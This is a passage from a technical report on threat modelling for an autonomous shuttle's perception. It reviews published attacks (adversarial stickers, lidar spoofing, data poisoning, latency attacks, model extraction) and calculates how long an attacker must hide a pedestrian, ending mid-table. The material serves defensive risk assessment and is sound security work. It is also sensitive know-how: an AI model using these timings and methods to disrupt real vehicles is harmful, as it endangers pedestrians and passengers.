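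The Group gave most risks to sensors lower scores, partly because of how it divided up the vehicle. It counts tricks that hide objects or create false ones as risks to the processing system, because it attributes their harm to that system's errors. A reader who looked only at the chapter on sensors would underestimate the risk from these tricks.

### Joining safety and security analysis

Some perception errors can arise either by accident or from an attack. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore combine TARA with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which the functional safety standard ISO 26262 sets out for accidental failures. In HARA, engineers rate how severe the harm is, how often the dangerous situation occurs and whether the driver can control it. In the joint procedure, they define the item once, study its functions and assets, identify hazards and threats side by side, and then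 rate the hazards and threats separately.

They apply it to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation to unfamiliar scenes, heavy computing demands, decisions that engineers can't trace, physically implausible outputs and lack of robustness to altered inputs. They name six assets but analyse only sensor data, the network's behaviour and its outputs. They leave out the runtime environment, the calibration data, and the update and training pipeline, on the grounds that these weaknesses don't directly affect them. Their main risk ratings are:

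| Threat scenario | Risk | Proposed response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A crafted object disturbs the sensor data | High | Robust training, detection |
| A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | High | Adversarial training |
| Manipulated images enter the training data | High | Monitoring of the dataset |
| An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | High | More varied data, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
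| Fast-changing scenes slow perception down | Medium | Faster model, better scheduling |
| An implausible object misleads the vehicle | Medium | Plausibility checks |
| Late outputs delay planning | Low | Acceptance with monitoring |

The joint analysis shows that the same weakness can be rated differently for safety and for security. Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs a fairly small safety problem but a larger security one, because an attacker can produce them on purpose. The HARA rating also assumes that a driver may be able to regain control after the system detects a false obstacle. This could be true for a Level 3 car, but the hazard would need a worse rating on the shuttle.

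Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, without incident data or a panel of experts, and that they cover only cameras. Their choice of item is also a limitation, because they analyse the perception module and assume that its errors reach the planner. The high rating for the sticker therefore doesn't account for a lidar that might still detect the vehicle. They also rate poisoned training data as a high risk but leave the training pipeline out of the assets they analyse. None of their security goals concerns confidentiality, so the analysis omits an attacker who only wants to copy the network. For the shuttle, the table is a good list of candidates, but the carmaker would have to rate them again.

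### Starting from unsafe actions

In STPA-Sec (systems-theoretic process analysis for security), analysts first name the losses they can't accept and the hazards that lead to them. They then look for control actions that would create those hazards, and only afterwards for causes. For example, the shuttle's brake command is dangerous if it doesn't come when a pedestrian is ahead, comes too late, or comes when the road is clear.

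Ghosh applied STPA-Sec to the same object classifier as the TARA. The first two hazards are that the vehicle fails to stop or manoeuvre for an object in its path, and that it reacts to an object that doesn't exist or doesn't matter. These closely match hiding and inventing objects, which STRIDE had mixed together. Ghosh then checked the classifier, the camera and the objects on the road for information that is wrong, badly timed, missing or available to the wrong recipient. The causes include tape or paint on an object, a projected image and damage to the lens.

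Ghosh concludes that STPA-Sec is better at finding malicious interactions with the road, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 deals with the vehicle's electrical and electronic assets. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because Ghosh's TARA includes a sticker on the camera lens and mentions tape on a traffic sign. An experienced analyst can find such attacks with either method.

The Denver cones are a clearer case for STPA-Sec. Putting a cone in front of the shuttle doesn't compromise the integrity of any asset in its perception chain, so an analyst checking those assets might find nothing wrong. An analyst using STPA-Sec would start from the shuttle's action and notice that it stays stopped for an object that doesn't matter. A TARA could catch this too, but only if someone had listed the transport service as an asset.

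STPA-Sec has no built-in way to rate risk, so Ghosh proposes using it to find causes, sorting these with STRIDE and then rating them as in a TARA. The proposed impact rating depends on the type of object:

I = S × O + T + Γ

S is the severity of the damage, O rates how often such objects are present, T is the recovery time and Γ is the financial loss. Ghosh also adds the network's robustness to the feasibility score. Rating a missed pedestrian differently from a missed car makes sense, but O is questionable for deliberate attacks. If pedestrians are rare on part of the shuttle's route, O lowers the impact of missing one there, even though an attacker can wait until someone crosses.

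### Exposure and severity across published attacks

Research on attacks can help a carmaker decide which of these threats to address first. Grosse and Alahi (2024), in *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, reviewed more than 170 papers and assessed attacks on AI for driving tasks from perception to control. They rate exposure and severity separately and qualitatively, which distinguishes a severe attack on a task with little exposure from a mild attack on a highly exposed one. As Pavlitska and colleagues note, this is not a complete TARA. Grosse and Alahi also found that research needs a better balance of sensors and threat models, with more work on attacks during training and on whole systems. A shortage of papers on an attack is therefore weak evidence that the shuttle is safe from it.

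*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) ranks eight categories of attack reported between 2017 and 2023 by how likely someone is to use them in real life. Printed images, flat patches and camouflage stickers ranked highest. A person can leave any of these at the roadside, so the shuttle's threat model should include them as ways to hide a pedestrian or alter a sign. It should also include the traffic cone, with "stop the service" as the goal and a note that the fix belongs in the planner and remote assistance, not the detection network.

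## What the attacker can reach and know

Anyone on the street can put a traffic cone in front of the shuttle. Hiding a pedestrian from the shuttle may require a laser, and replacing the detection network requires access to the shuttle's computers or its supplier's. Access determines what an attacker can change, and knowledge helps them choose a change that works. A threat model should record the two separately, because a stranger at the roadside may have studied a copy of the network for months, while a mechanic who can reach every cable may know nothing about the network.

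*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorts published attacks by route. Of these attacks, 63.0% altered the physical surroundings, 27.8% aimed a signal at a sensor, and 11.1% used "cyber-layer" access, with a little overlap. The cyber layer includes both the vehicle's software and the place where engineers develop it. For the shuttle, it helps to treat these two separately because different companies guard them.

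### The road scene

An attacker at the roadside can change the appearance, shape and position of objects. Shen and colleagues list stickers on signs, patterns on cars and clothes, 3D-printed objects, and a drone that holds up a board so that a lidar detector misses the car ahead. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) limits the attacker to ordinary things such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles and cars that obey the traffic rules. This attacker targets the planner, which may stop or detour unnecessarily for such objects.

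This attacker can't tamper with the software. They also can't adjust a printed pattern as the shuttle approaches, even though the camera's view of it keeps changing. Attackers compensate by designing one pattern to work at many distances and angles, according to *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers. A flat sticker also does little to a lidar, which measures shape. To deceive both of the shuttle's sensors, the attacker would need an object designed for both, which researchers have built.

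The attacker only has to put the object in place and hope that nobody removes it before the shuttle arrives. The attack doesn't depend on a fault inside the shuttle.

### Light or radio aimed at a sensor

An attacker can use a laser to send fake echoes to a lidar, which adds false points or masks real ones. Laser or infrared light can distort a camera image, and sound can disturb a camera's stabiliser. These attacks don't change the stored software, and the false readings generally end when the signal does.

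According to Zhang and colleagues, the attacker controls only a limited number of lidar points within a narrow angle, bad weather weakens the attack, and newer lidars vary or mark their pulses to reject false echoes. Faking an object less than 5 m from a modern lidar also remains difficult, because a real object that close returns a dense cloud of points.

The close-range limit doesn't protect the shuttle much. The shuttle needs 20.7 m to stop, so an attacker who hides a pedestrian until it is that close doesn't need to keep hiding her at 5 m. An attacker who wants hard braking can also avoid the limit by faking a moving car at medium range, since the prediction software may extend the car's path into the shuttle's.

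*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) reports that lidar point clouds are less susceptible to adversarial attacks than images, though attacks on them are becoming more common and more sophisticated. The shuttle's lidar may therefore detect some of what the camera misses. Few published results show how often this happens. Zhang and colleagues list 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, of which researchers had tested only four against combined sensors.

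The attacker needs suitable equipment, a position within range, and a sensor that accepts the false signal. As with the roadside sticker, they don't have to break in first.

### The vehicle's internal network

An attacker inside the shuttle's computers can alter the images before they reach the detection network, edit the object list, change the brake command or delay any of these. Shen and colleagues give the example of driving software whose parts exchange messages through the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robots. Autoware and early versions of Baidu's Apollo work this way. An attacker who takes over one part can change the messages between the others.

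The intruder can't change the road scene or make the brakes stronger. Independent limits in the brake or steering controller may also block an extreme command.

This attack is possible only if something has already failed. The attacker may have broken in over a wireless link, infected a maintenance laptop or reached the wiring in an unlocked depot. The shuttle must also have accepted messages without checking who sent them. Conventional vehicle security deals with these failures, and the remedies in R155 are much better suited to them than to a sticker on a sign.

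### Updates and training data

An attacker in the update chain can replace the network, and an attacker in the training chain can influence what it learns. Every shuttle that receives the bad version has the same fault. But an outsider who slips pictures into the training data can't be sure what the network will learn from them, or whether the supplier will retrain it on cleaner data. If the fault needs a trigger, such as the yellow sticky note in BSI's example, someone still has to put the trigger on the road.

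This route works only if the supplier accepted bad data or a bad model, or if someone tampered with a release. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Outsiders had access to the training data in 6.6% of cases, and in only 4.7% they could also submit inputs to the finished model, which a trigger requires. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared, the attack altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, a share that outsiders could rarely control in practice.

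Poisoning may be less remote than these figures suggest, because 48.1% of the respondents also said that they take models from third parties and train them further. An attacker could therefore get a manipulated model into the shuttle's supply chain without touching the supplier's own data. The carmaker should ask where the network's initial weights came from as well as who labelled the pictures.

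### Four kinds of knowledge

An attacker with **full knowledge** can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the network's output. Shen and colleagues' definition of a white-box attacker also includes knowledge of the sensor settings and the design of the rest of the driving system. Of the attacks in their review, 66.7% assumed this much knowledge. A further 24.1% were "grey-box", meaning the attacker lacks the weights but knows something else, such as the network's confidence scores or the sensor settings, and 9.3% were black-box.

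With a **substitute model**, the attacker prepares the attack on a similar network and hopes it also works on the target. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) points out that this does not require repeated queries to the target.

An attacker who sees **only the outputs** tries one input after another and keeps what works. Grosse and colleagues give a minimum number of queries for 11 methods, and for eight of them it is between 100 and 1,000. An attacker at the kerb gets one query each time the shuttle passes, and learns only whether it braked. A strange object at the roadside on each of a hundred passes would probably attract attention.

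A **bought vehicle** removes that difficulty, because the owner can show its camera thousands of pictures in a garage, record the reactions and open the computer. Anyone can buy an ordinary car. A shuttle is harder to get, but an attacker could use a retired one or another vehicle with the same supplier's network.

Some attacks also depend on knowing what the vehicle senses at that moment. Zhang and colleagues doubt one published attack because it adjusts false satellite-navigation signals using the victim's lidar data, which a remote attacker is unlikely to have.

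### Four requirements and an argument for secrecy

*Crash Course* (Marchiori, Brighente and Conti, 2024) argues that published attacks require too much of the attacker. It examines 14 attacks on driving tasks and finds that each has at least one of four common requirements.

| Requirement | Marchiori and colleagues' objection |
| --- | --- |
| The model's parameters | Makers guard them, so complete access is often unrealistic |
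| The model's output | The attacker would have to own the vehicle's recognition model to query it |
| Direct control of the input | The attacker must already have taken over the internal network |
| A physical object | The attacker must know the vehicle's road, and light or weather can spoil the effect |

They conclude that closed model architectures reduce several threats at every level of automation. They acknowledge that this is "security by obscurity" but consider restricted access the best solution until effective defences exist.

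Their objections are sound for an attacker who has just noticed a self-driving car and knows nothing about it. They are weaker for the shuttle, which follows a published route, so the attacker knows where to put a sign and can wait for suitable light. A determined attacker may also be willing to buy a vehicle. Marchiori and colleagues also say that applying a finely calculated pattern to a real sign would mean reprinting the whole sign, but Wang and colleagues count whole-sign posters among the cheapest and most easily deployed attacks.

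Marchiori and colleagues accept that an attacker could use a substitute model, but call this "not optimal" because simple manipulations that need no such model often work better. That undermines their case for secrecy, since an attacker has less need to know what is kept secret if simple manipulations work better.

### Why secrecy is a weak assumption

Anyone who has the vehicle has physical access to the network running in it. Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, ran 15 popular image-recognition architectures on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded devices, and measured the electromagnetic radiation from its graphics processor. A second neural network could easily identify from the radiation which architecture was running. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that such processors also leak the network's weights.

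Horváth and colleagues tested known architectures on a small board, and a supplier's own design in a larger computer may be harder to recognise. There is also no public sign that anyone has done this to a vehicle in service. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) say they know of no reports of models stolen from autonomous vehicles, but they cite a study in which researchers copied some AI components by observing data on a vehicle computer's internal connections.

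Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect most attackers to have only black-box access unless there has been a breach. They still want auditors to have white-box access, in confidence, so that the audit covers the worst case. The same division makes sense for the shuttle. Secrecy can lower the estimated likelihood of an attack, but the carmaker still needs to know what happens if the weights leak, because it can't make them secret again. It would have to replace the network, and even then old attacks might work on the new one.

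### Whether attacks carry over

The value of a substitute model depends on transfer, which is how often an attack prepared on one model works on another. Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018), in an early study called *DARTS*, prepared altered signs using one sign-reading network and filmed them in drive-by tests. A second network misread the two most successful kinds of sign about 97% of the time, but a sign based on a logo only 33% of the time. They tested the signs that had worked best on the first network, which an attacker could identify without access to the second. Each rate is therefore for the best-performing sign of its kind, not an average.

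Later results depend heavily on how similar the two networks are. *AdvSerial* (2026) tests printed patterns against pedestrian detectors for roadside cameras:

| Prepared on | Tried on | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv2, an older relative | 87% |
| YOLO models | Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector | 4–30% |
| YOLO models | D-DETR, a transformer-based detector | 16–62% |
| D-DETR | YOLO models | 74–75% |

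An attacker who knows which family the shuttle's network belongs to therefore has a large advantage. Horváth and colleagues obtained this kind of information from radiation. The results are also uneven across substitute models. If the shuttle used a YOLO model, a tester might get a very different result with Faster R-CNN as the substitute than with D-DETR.

Other researchers report better transfer between detector families. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) finds that patterns transfer from YOLO models to Faster R-CNN and back. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) prepares each pattern on two detectors at once, and the pattern also degrades detectors not used to prepare it. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026),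 camouflage on vehicles lowers a standard detection score by at least 47.1% on unfamiliar detectors. The methods and measures differ too much for a direct comparison with *AdvSerial*, but a low transfer rate for one attack does not mean that other attacks will also transfer poorly.

An attack prepared on a computer also has to work in the physical world. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measures the confidence with which two detectors recognised objects. Digital patches lowered YOLOv3's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but with printed copies it was 0.88. Faster R-CNN's average fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with digital patches and only to 0.93 with printed ones. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* notes that patterns prepared on low-resolution pictures usually do poorly in high-resolution driving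 scenes.

Attacks rarely transferred to the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested, and poor reproduction of the attacks probably wasn't the reason. Their reproductions succeeded 60.5% to 98.7% of the time on research models, close to or above the original attacks' rates. The shuttle's carmaker shouldn't assume that attacks built on a substitute network will or won't transfer. It owns the real network, so it can measure transfer from several substitutes.

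### What access is realistic

Fernández Llorca and colleagues sort attacks by how close to real traffic someone has demonstrated them:

- **Level I:** on an algorithm of a type used in vehicles, but for an unrelated task such as detecting faces.
- **Level II:** on a relevant task, such as classifying traffic signs.
- **Level III:** on a relevant task, with experiments in a vehicle or similar testbed.
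- **Level IV:** on a vehicle on the road.

They place most of their examples at level II, including graffiti that changes how a network reads a sign and objects that deceive lidar detectors. One attack on traffic signs and a lane-detection backdoor tested on a small vehicle reach level III. Their only clear level IV example is a Tesla's crash with a truck, which they think probably didn't involve an attacker. They know of no poisoning incidents. The Denver cones would now qualify for level IV if the threat model counts the planner's response as a vulnerability.

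The levels describe the evidence for an attack, not the access it requires. A level II sticker that any passer-by could use may deserve attention before a level III attack that requires a break-in. Fernández Llorca and colleagues also warn that a vulnerability can first appear at level III or IV, without earlier research, so a low level is a poor reason to leave an attack out.

In Grosse and colleagues' survey, only 4.1% of respondents described a system where outsiders had the access needed for a white-box attack with altered inputs, compared with 34.6% for a black-box attack. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research is often too generous to the attacker, although all six types of attack they studied were possible in some of the systems.

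The survey is a poor guide to the exact odds of each kind of access for a vehicle. Only 9.2% of the respondents' companies were in the automotive industry or supplied it. The answers also leave out undetected theft, because respondents could report only the access they knew about. And a vehicle is more exposed to outside inputs than a model on a company's own server, where the company can refuse queries, because anyone can stand in front of a shuttle. The closest match to a vehicle may be the 7.4% of respondents whose systems let outsiders submit inputs without seeing the outputs. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on transfer for such cases.

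### Starting with the attacker inside

In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain take the opposite approach and assume an attacker who is already inside the software, knows the whole model, and can delay or alter data. They ran the measured tests on a small robot car that used one camera to follow a track at 1–2 m/s. Each attack was tested in ten runs, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds of attack. "Steering deviation" is the average difference from normal steering values.

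| Attack | Steering deviation | Increase in processing time | Fall in frame rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Replace the network's output | 0.723 | 2% | 0.3% |
| Alter the image in ten calculated steps | 0.419 | 3,360% | 68.5% |
| Replace the image with a synthetic road | 0.342 | 9% | 0.8% |
| Alter the image in one calculated step | 0.272 | 24% | 21.1% |
| Drop frames | 0.083 | 25% | 74.8% |
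| Project false lane lines onto the track | 0.274 | None | None |

The largest average deviation came from replacing the network's output, though it varied greatly between runs. This attack requires no knowledge of the network, and a more robust network wouldn't prevent it. The ten-step attack made full use of the attacker's knowledge, but it overloaded the car's computer, and a monitor could easily detect the overload. Projecting lane lines requires no break-in or knowledge of the network, and it disturbed the steering about as much as the one-step attack did. Nguyen and colleagues caution against ranking the attacks by overall severity because their aims differ.

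A test that assumes the attacker has already broken in can show how far the damage could spread. On the shuttle, losing 75% of frames would leave about 21 of the 85 images the camera records before the last chance to brake. The carmaker could check whether 21 images are enough, whether the brake controller rejects a forged command, and whether anyone would notice the intrusion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest authenticating commands and discarding old frames, but they didn't test any defences.

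The experiments can't show how likely a break-in is. They used small cars without lidar and measured proxies for collisions, not collisions themselves. They also can't show what a sticker would do, because the attacker inserted the calculated image changes after the camera had taken the picture. A carmaker that used only this threat model might protect its internal messages well but never test its cars against altered signs.

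### The shuttle's access table

The shuttle's threat model needs to list all four routes and, for each one, what the carmaker should assume the attacker knows. How long the access lasts goes in a separate entry.

| Route | Attacker can change | Attacker can't change | What must have gone wrong | Knowledge to assume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road scene | Signs, objects, clothing | Data and software in the shuttle | Nothing inside the shuttle; nobody removed the object | A good substitute model, perhaps from a bought vehicle |
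| Light or radio | Readings of the targeted sensor | Stored software, or the other sensor without a second attack | Nothing inside the shuttle; the sensor accepted a false signal | A good substitute model and the sensor's type |
| Internal network | Images, object list, commands, timing | The road scene, the physical limits of the brakes | A break-in, or unsupervised access at the depot | Full knowledge, since an intruder may copy the network |
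| Updates and training | The network in every shuttle that receives it | The road scene, without a second route | The supplier accepted bad data or a bad model, or someone tampered with a release | Partial for an outside data source, full for an insider |

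## How much time the attacker has

An attacker beside the shuttle's route may spend months preparing an attack that has to work for about three seconds. If a threat model lists the attacker's time only as "limited", a reader can't tell whether the limit applies to the preparation or to the attack itself.

### Four time limits

| Time limit | What ends it | On the shuttle's route |
| --- | --- | --- |
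| Preparing the attack | The attack works, or the attacker gives up | Weeks or months with a substitute model |
| Reaching the target | The shuttle drives out of range | Some seconds on each pass |
| Leaving an object unnoticed | Someone removes it | Until the next inspection |
| Keeping perception wrong | The shuttle can no longer stop in time | 2.8 seconds |

Long preparation can make an attack very quick to carry out. For example, a pattern that took months to design may take ten seconds to stick on a sign. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends separating the one-time effort of developing an attack from the effort of each attempt, and counting failed attempts too.

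A fixed route gives the attacker many attempts. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) assumes an attacker who places a lidar spoofer beside the known route of a vehicle such as an autonomous bus and identifies the lidar from its appearance or documents. If the bus passes every 15 minutes for 12 hours a day, this attacker gets 48 attempts a day. A private car that rarely takes the same road gives the attacker far fewer.

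How long an object stays unnoticed depends on how often the operator inspects the route. With weekly inspections, a sticker put up just after one can affect more than 300 shuttle passes. Daily inspections would reduce this to 48. A laser or projector leaves no mark on the sign, but the equipment has to be there when the shuttle arrives. A poisoned network stays in use until the supplier replaces it.

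A TARA scores preparation time and the window of opportunity, which is how easily and for how long an attacker can reach the target. How long perception must stay wrong depends on the vehicle's speed, sensors and brakes, so the carmaker has to calculate that time separately.

### The seconds before the last chance to brake

The time for which an attacker has to hide a pedestrian standing in the road is

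T = D/v − t − v/(2a)

where D is the distance of first detection, v the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, the shuttle would take 4.3 seconds to cover the 60 m to the pedestrian. The delay takes up 0.5 seconds of that, and the braking distance is worth another 1.0 second at full speed, which leaves 2.8 seconds. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time she must stay hidden | Camera frames |
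| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | 6.1 s | 183 |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | 4.1 s | 123 |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | 2.8 s | 85 |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | 1.9 s | 57 |
| 80 km/h | 46.4 m | 0.6 s | 18 |
| 100 km/h | 69.0 m | None | 0 |

At 100 km/h, the shuttle would hit the pedestrian even without an attack. It would detect her at 60 m and brake as hard as it could, but would still be travelling at about 40 km/h when it reached her. Ordinary safety analysis would rule out this speed, because above about 92 km/h the shuttle can't stop within its detection range.

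At 80 km/h, the shuttle passes the same safety check with more than 13 m to spare, but an attacker needs to keep perception wrong for only 18 frames. A speed limit based on accidents alone can therefore leave very little margin against attacks. When the carmaker sets the speed limit in the operational design domain, it should also consider how long a realistic attacker could keep perception wrong. Halving the speed from 60 to 30 km/h more than triples how long the attacker must do so.

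The limit should also vary with the weather. If fog reduces the detection distance to 40 m, the attacker needs only 1.4 seconds at 50 km/h, and the shuttle would have to slow to about 36 km/h to restore the original 2.8 seconds. An attacker can wait for fog, so a limit calculated for clear weather is not enough if the shuttle also runs in fog.

Where the pedestrian appears matters even more. If she steps out from behind a parked van 25 m ahead, the attacker has to hide her for only 0.3 seconds, or about nine frames. At 30 km/h, the attacker would have to hide her for 1.9 seconds. This is a good reason for the shuttle to slow down beside parked vehicles, even where the road is otherwise suitable for 50 km/h.

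The 2.8 seconds are the minimum needed to cause any contact. If the shuttle detects the pedestrian just after it could last have stopped in time, it hits her at walking pace or less. An attacker who wants a serious collision has to hide her for longer. Doing so until the shuttle is 10 m away takes 3.6 seconds and leads to an impact at about 44 km/h.

### What tracking changes

If one correct detection is enough to start the brakes, as assumed so far, an attack that hides the pedestrian in 99% of frames has a 43% chance of hiding her in all 85, and one that works in 95% of frames has about a 1% chance. This calculation treats the frames as independent. In practice, the attack's failures tend to cluster, for example when the shuttle gets close enough to detect the pedestrian despite the attack.

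Trackers usually require more than one detection. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how a tracker creates a track only after it has detected an object in several consecutive frames, and deletes the track only after the object has been missing for a longer period. Recommended thresholds for a camera at 30 frames a second are 6 frames (0.2 seconds) to create a track and 60 frames (2 seconds) to delete it.

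With the creation threshold, an attacker who hides the pedestrian from the start only has to prevent six correct detections in a row. An attack that works in 90% of frames will almost certainly succeed against a shuttle that waits for six detections in a row, though it would almost certainly fail against one that brakes for a single detection. An attack that works in only half the frames still has a roughly even chance against the shuttle that waits for six.

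The deletion threshold helps if the shuttle is already tracking her. Her track survives 60 missed frames, during which the shuttle travels 27.8 m. An attack that starts when she is less than 48.5 m away therefore can't remove the track before the last chance to brake. However, the tracker only estimates her position during those frames, and the estimate may be wrong if she changes direction.

Jia and colleagues argue that simply hiding an object is impractical, because an attack would need a success rate above 98% to last through a deletion threshold of 60 frames in a row. No attack they knew of came close to that rate. Their argument applies to objects the system is already tracking, and they note that real systems often use smaller thresholds.

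Their own attack, tracker hijacking, avoids the problem by shifting the detected object slightly instead of only hiding it. The tracker matches the shifted detection to the existing track and calculates the wrong direction of movement. When the attack ends, the real object no longer matches its old track. The false track can continue for two seconds, and the tracker doesn't register the real object until it has been detected for six frames.

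Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 hand-picked driving videos. The attack needed two or three consecutive frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while only hiding the object succeeded at most 25% of the time. Success meant that the real object had lost its track, not that a car had crashed. The tests altered recorded video, so they don't show that a printed pattern could produce such a precise shift on the road.

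For the shuttle, the main danger from hijacking is a false obstacle. If a parked car appears for two seconds to be pulling out, the shuttle has time to brake from 50 to about 12 km/h. Making a real obstacle disappear for 0.2 seconds is much less useful to the attacker, because the shuttle travels only 2.8 m in that time and normally has many other chances to detect the obstacle.

A short gap in perception can be more dangerous when vehicles follow each other closely. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated a car following another on a highway. When the car ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, collisions occurred in 27.3% of runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as new and braked 0.6 seconds late on average. The 2.8 seconds calculated for a standing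 pedestrian therefore can't be a general limit for the shuttle.

Phantoms need even less time. Of the phantoms that triggered emergency braking, 72.6% lasted less than 0.3 seconds. Ganiuly and colleagues suggest that the controller wait for an obstacle to persist before it brakes hard. On the shuttle, each 0.1 seconds of waiting would add 1.4 m to the stopping distance for a real pedestrian.

An attacker can also break a track without hiding anything. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" in recorded driving data. After half a second, the tracker had discarded the car's track, and the new "motorcycle" track was too short for the system to predict the car's movement. The result depends on the tracker. Half a second is only 15 frames on the shuttle's camera.

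### Slowing perception down

A correct perception result that arrives 2.8 seconds late affects the shuttle in the same way as hiding the pedestrian for 2.8 seconds. In a latency attack, the attacker tries to cause such a delay by giving the software more work.

An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes, so an image that produces thousands of false boxes takes longer to process. But detectors usually limit how many boxes they pass on. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore targets the tracker as well. It makes false objects appear in different parts of the image at different times, and the tracker keeps checking them because it doesn't delete lost objects immediately.

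On one common combination of detector and tracker, the attack raised processing time from about 21 ms to 1,082 ms per image. An earlier attack on the detector alone reached 411 ms. The extra second would increase the shuttle's stopping distance from 20.7 m to about 35 m, so it could still stop for a pedestrian detected at 60 m. But it would process only two or three images in 2.8 seconds instead of 85, which would make a simultaneous hiding attack much easier.

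The longest delay in the *SlowTrack* tests, 4.1 seconds, would be enough on its own. But it occurred with a tracking system that was too slow to keep up with the shuttle's camera even without an attack, taking about 0.16 seconds per image. All the attacks assumed full knowledge of the detector, and the main tests changed the images digitally. *SlowTrack* does not establish whether the attack works in the physical world.

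In a follow-up, *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) use a projector to cast patterns onto surfaces around the victim. An attacker could mount the projector on a nearby car or a drone. They report an average latency of 2.5 seconds, about nine times what the *SlowTrack* method achieved in physical settings. If all 2.5 seconds were added to the shuttle's normal delay, the shuttle would stop less than 5 m from the pedestrian, or hit her if it were travelling at 60 km/h.

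Other results are much weaker. Gu and colleagues' Groundswell attack increased the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000 but raised the total processing time only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. The extra 26 ms would add 36 cm to the shuttle's stopping distance. The delay could accumulate, however, because the camera records a new image every 33 ms. If the software processed every image in order, it would be about 0.7 seconds behind after 85 images. Dropping old images would prevent this backlog.

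Gu and colleagues also report an independent evaluation of four attacks on the step that removes duplicate detections, across 15 versions and sizes of the YOLO detector. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes, so the attacker would have to know the exact model. Each of three defences also removed the attacks' effect on the number of final detections. The evaluation didn't include *SlowTrack* or *SlowPerception*, but both assume that the attacker knows the detector, so the delays they report are better evidence about an attacker who has stolen the network than about one who has only a projector.

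Gu and colleagues point out that perception has no universal deadline, because the acceptable delay depends on speed, braking distance and the design of the system. It also depends on the task. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving*, a 2026 study, tested networks that drive directly from sensor data in simulation. Added delays of up to 100 ms caused few failures, but at 200 ms the cars collided in 83–100% of runs. In the shuttle's emergency braking, 200 ms would add only 2.8 m to the stopping distance. A carmaker that calculates its deadline from braking alone could therefore set it much too late for steering.

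The shuttle could monitor its processing time and slow down when perception falls behind. This would protect the pedestrian, but an attacker who only wants to stop the service could exploit it.

### Attacks on live sensor data

A sticker requires no calculation once it is in place. An attacker who alters images inside the shuttle may have to calculate a new change for each frame, and the camera's frames are 33 ms apart. The usual methods start a new optimisation for every image. Tennessee Tech's *Cyber Attack to Machine Learning Model* describes an alternative by Yoon, Jafarnejadsani and Voulgaris (2023), which generates the changes in real time and learns when an attack is likely to work. They tested it in simulation and on a small drone in an office, so it is unclear how well it would work on a road vehicle.

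Newer attacks can be computed almost as fast as the shuttle's camera captures frames. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack on vehicles that share perception data. Each frame takes about 36 ms to compute on a server, compared with more than 70 ms for older methods. This is fast enough for a lidar with ten scans a second, but not quite fast enough to alter every frame from the shuttle's camera. The attacker may not need to alter every frame, though. A method that takes 80 ms could still alter one frame in three, which is enough to prevent six correct detections in a row if each altered frame hides the pedestrian.

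An attacker can avoid the calculation by replaying old data. Kim and Kaur describe an attacker who feeds old lidar data into the live stream while the car ahead is slowing down, which may make the victim brake abruptly for an obstacle that isn't there. On the shuttle's fixed route, an intruder could record an empty stretch of road on one pass and replay about three seconds of it on another. The recording would have to match the shuttle's speed and position, but the intruder wouldn't need to know anything about the network. Checking that sensor data is authentic and recent would help.

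### Lidar spoofing at driving speed

Before 2025, researchers had tested lidar spoofing on moving vehicles only at about 5 km/h or less. Sato and colleagues built roadside equipment that automatically tracks an approaching car's lidar from up to 110 m away. They drove a car at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, with four runs at each speed, and used lasers to remove the pedestrian from the lidar data.

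The tests used two recent lidars with different detection software. The table gives the share of measurements in which the system missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are for 50 km/h, the shuttle's speed.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, attacked | Livox Horizon, normal | Hesai AT128, attacked | Hesai AT128, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
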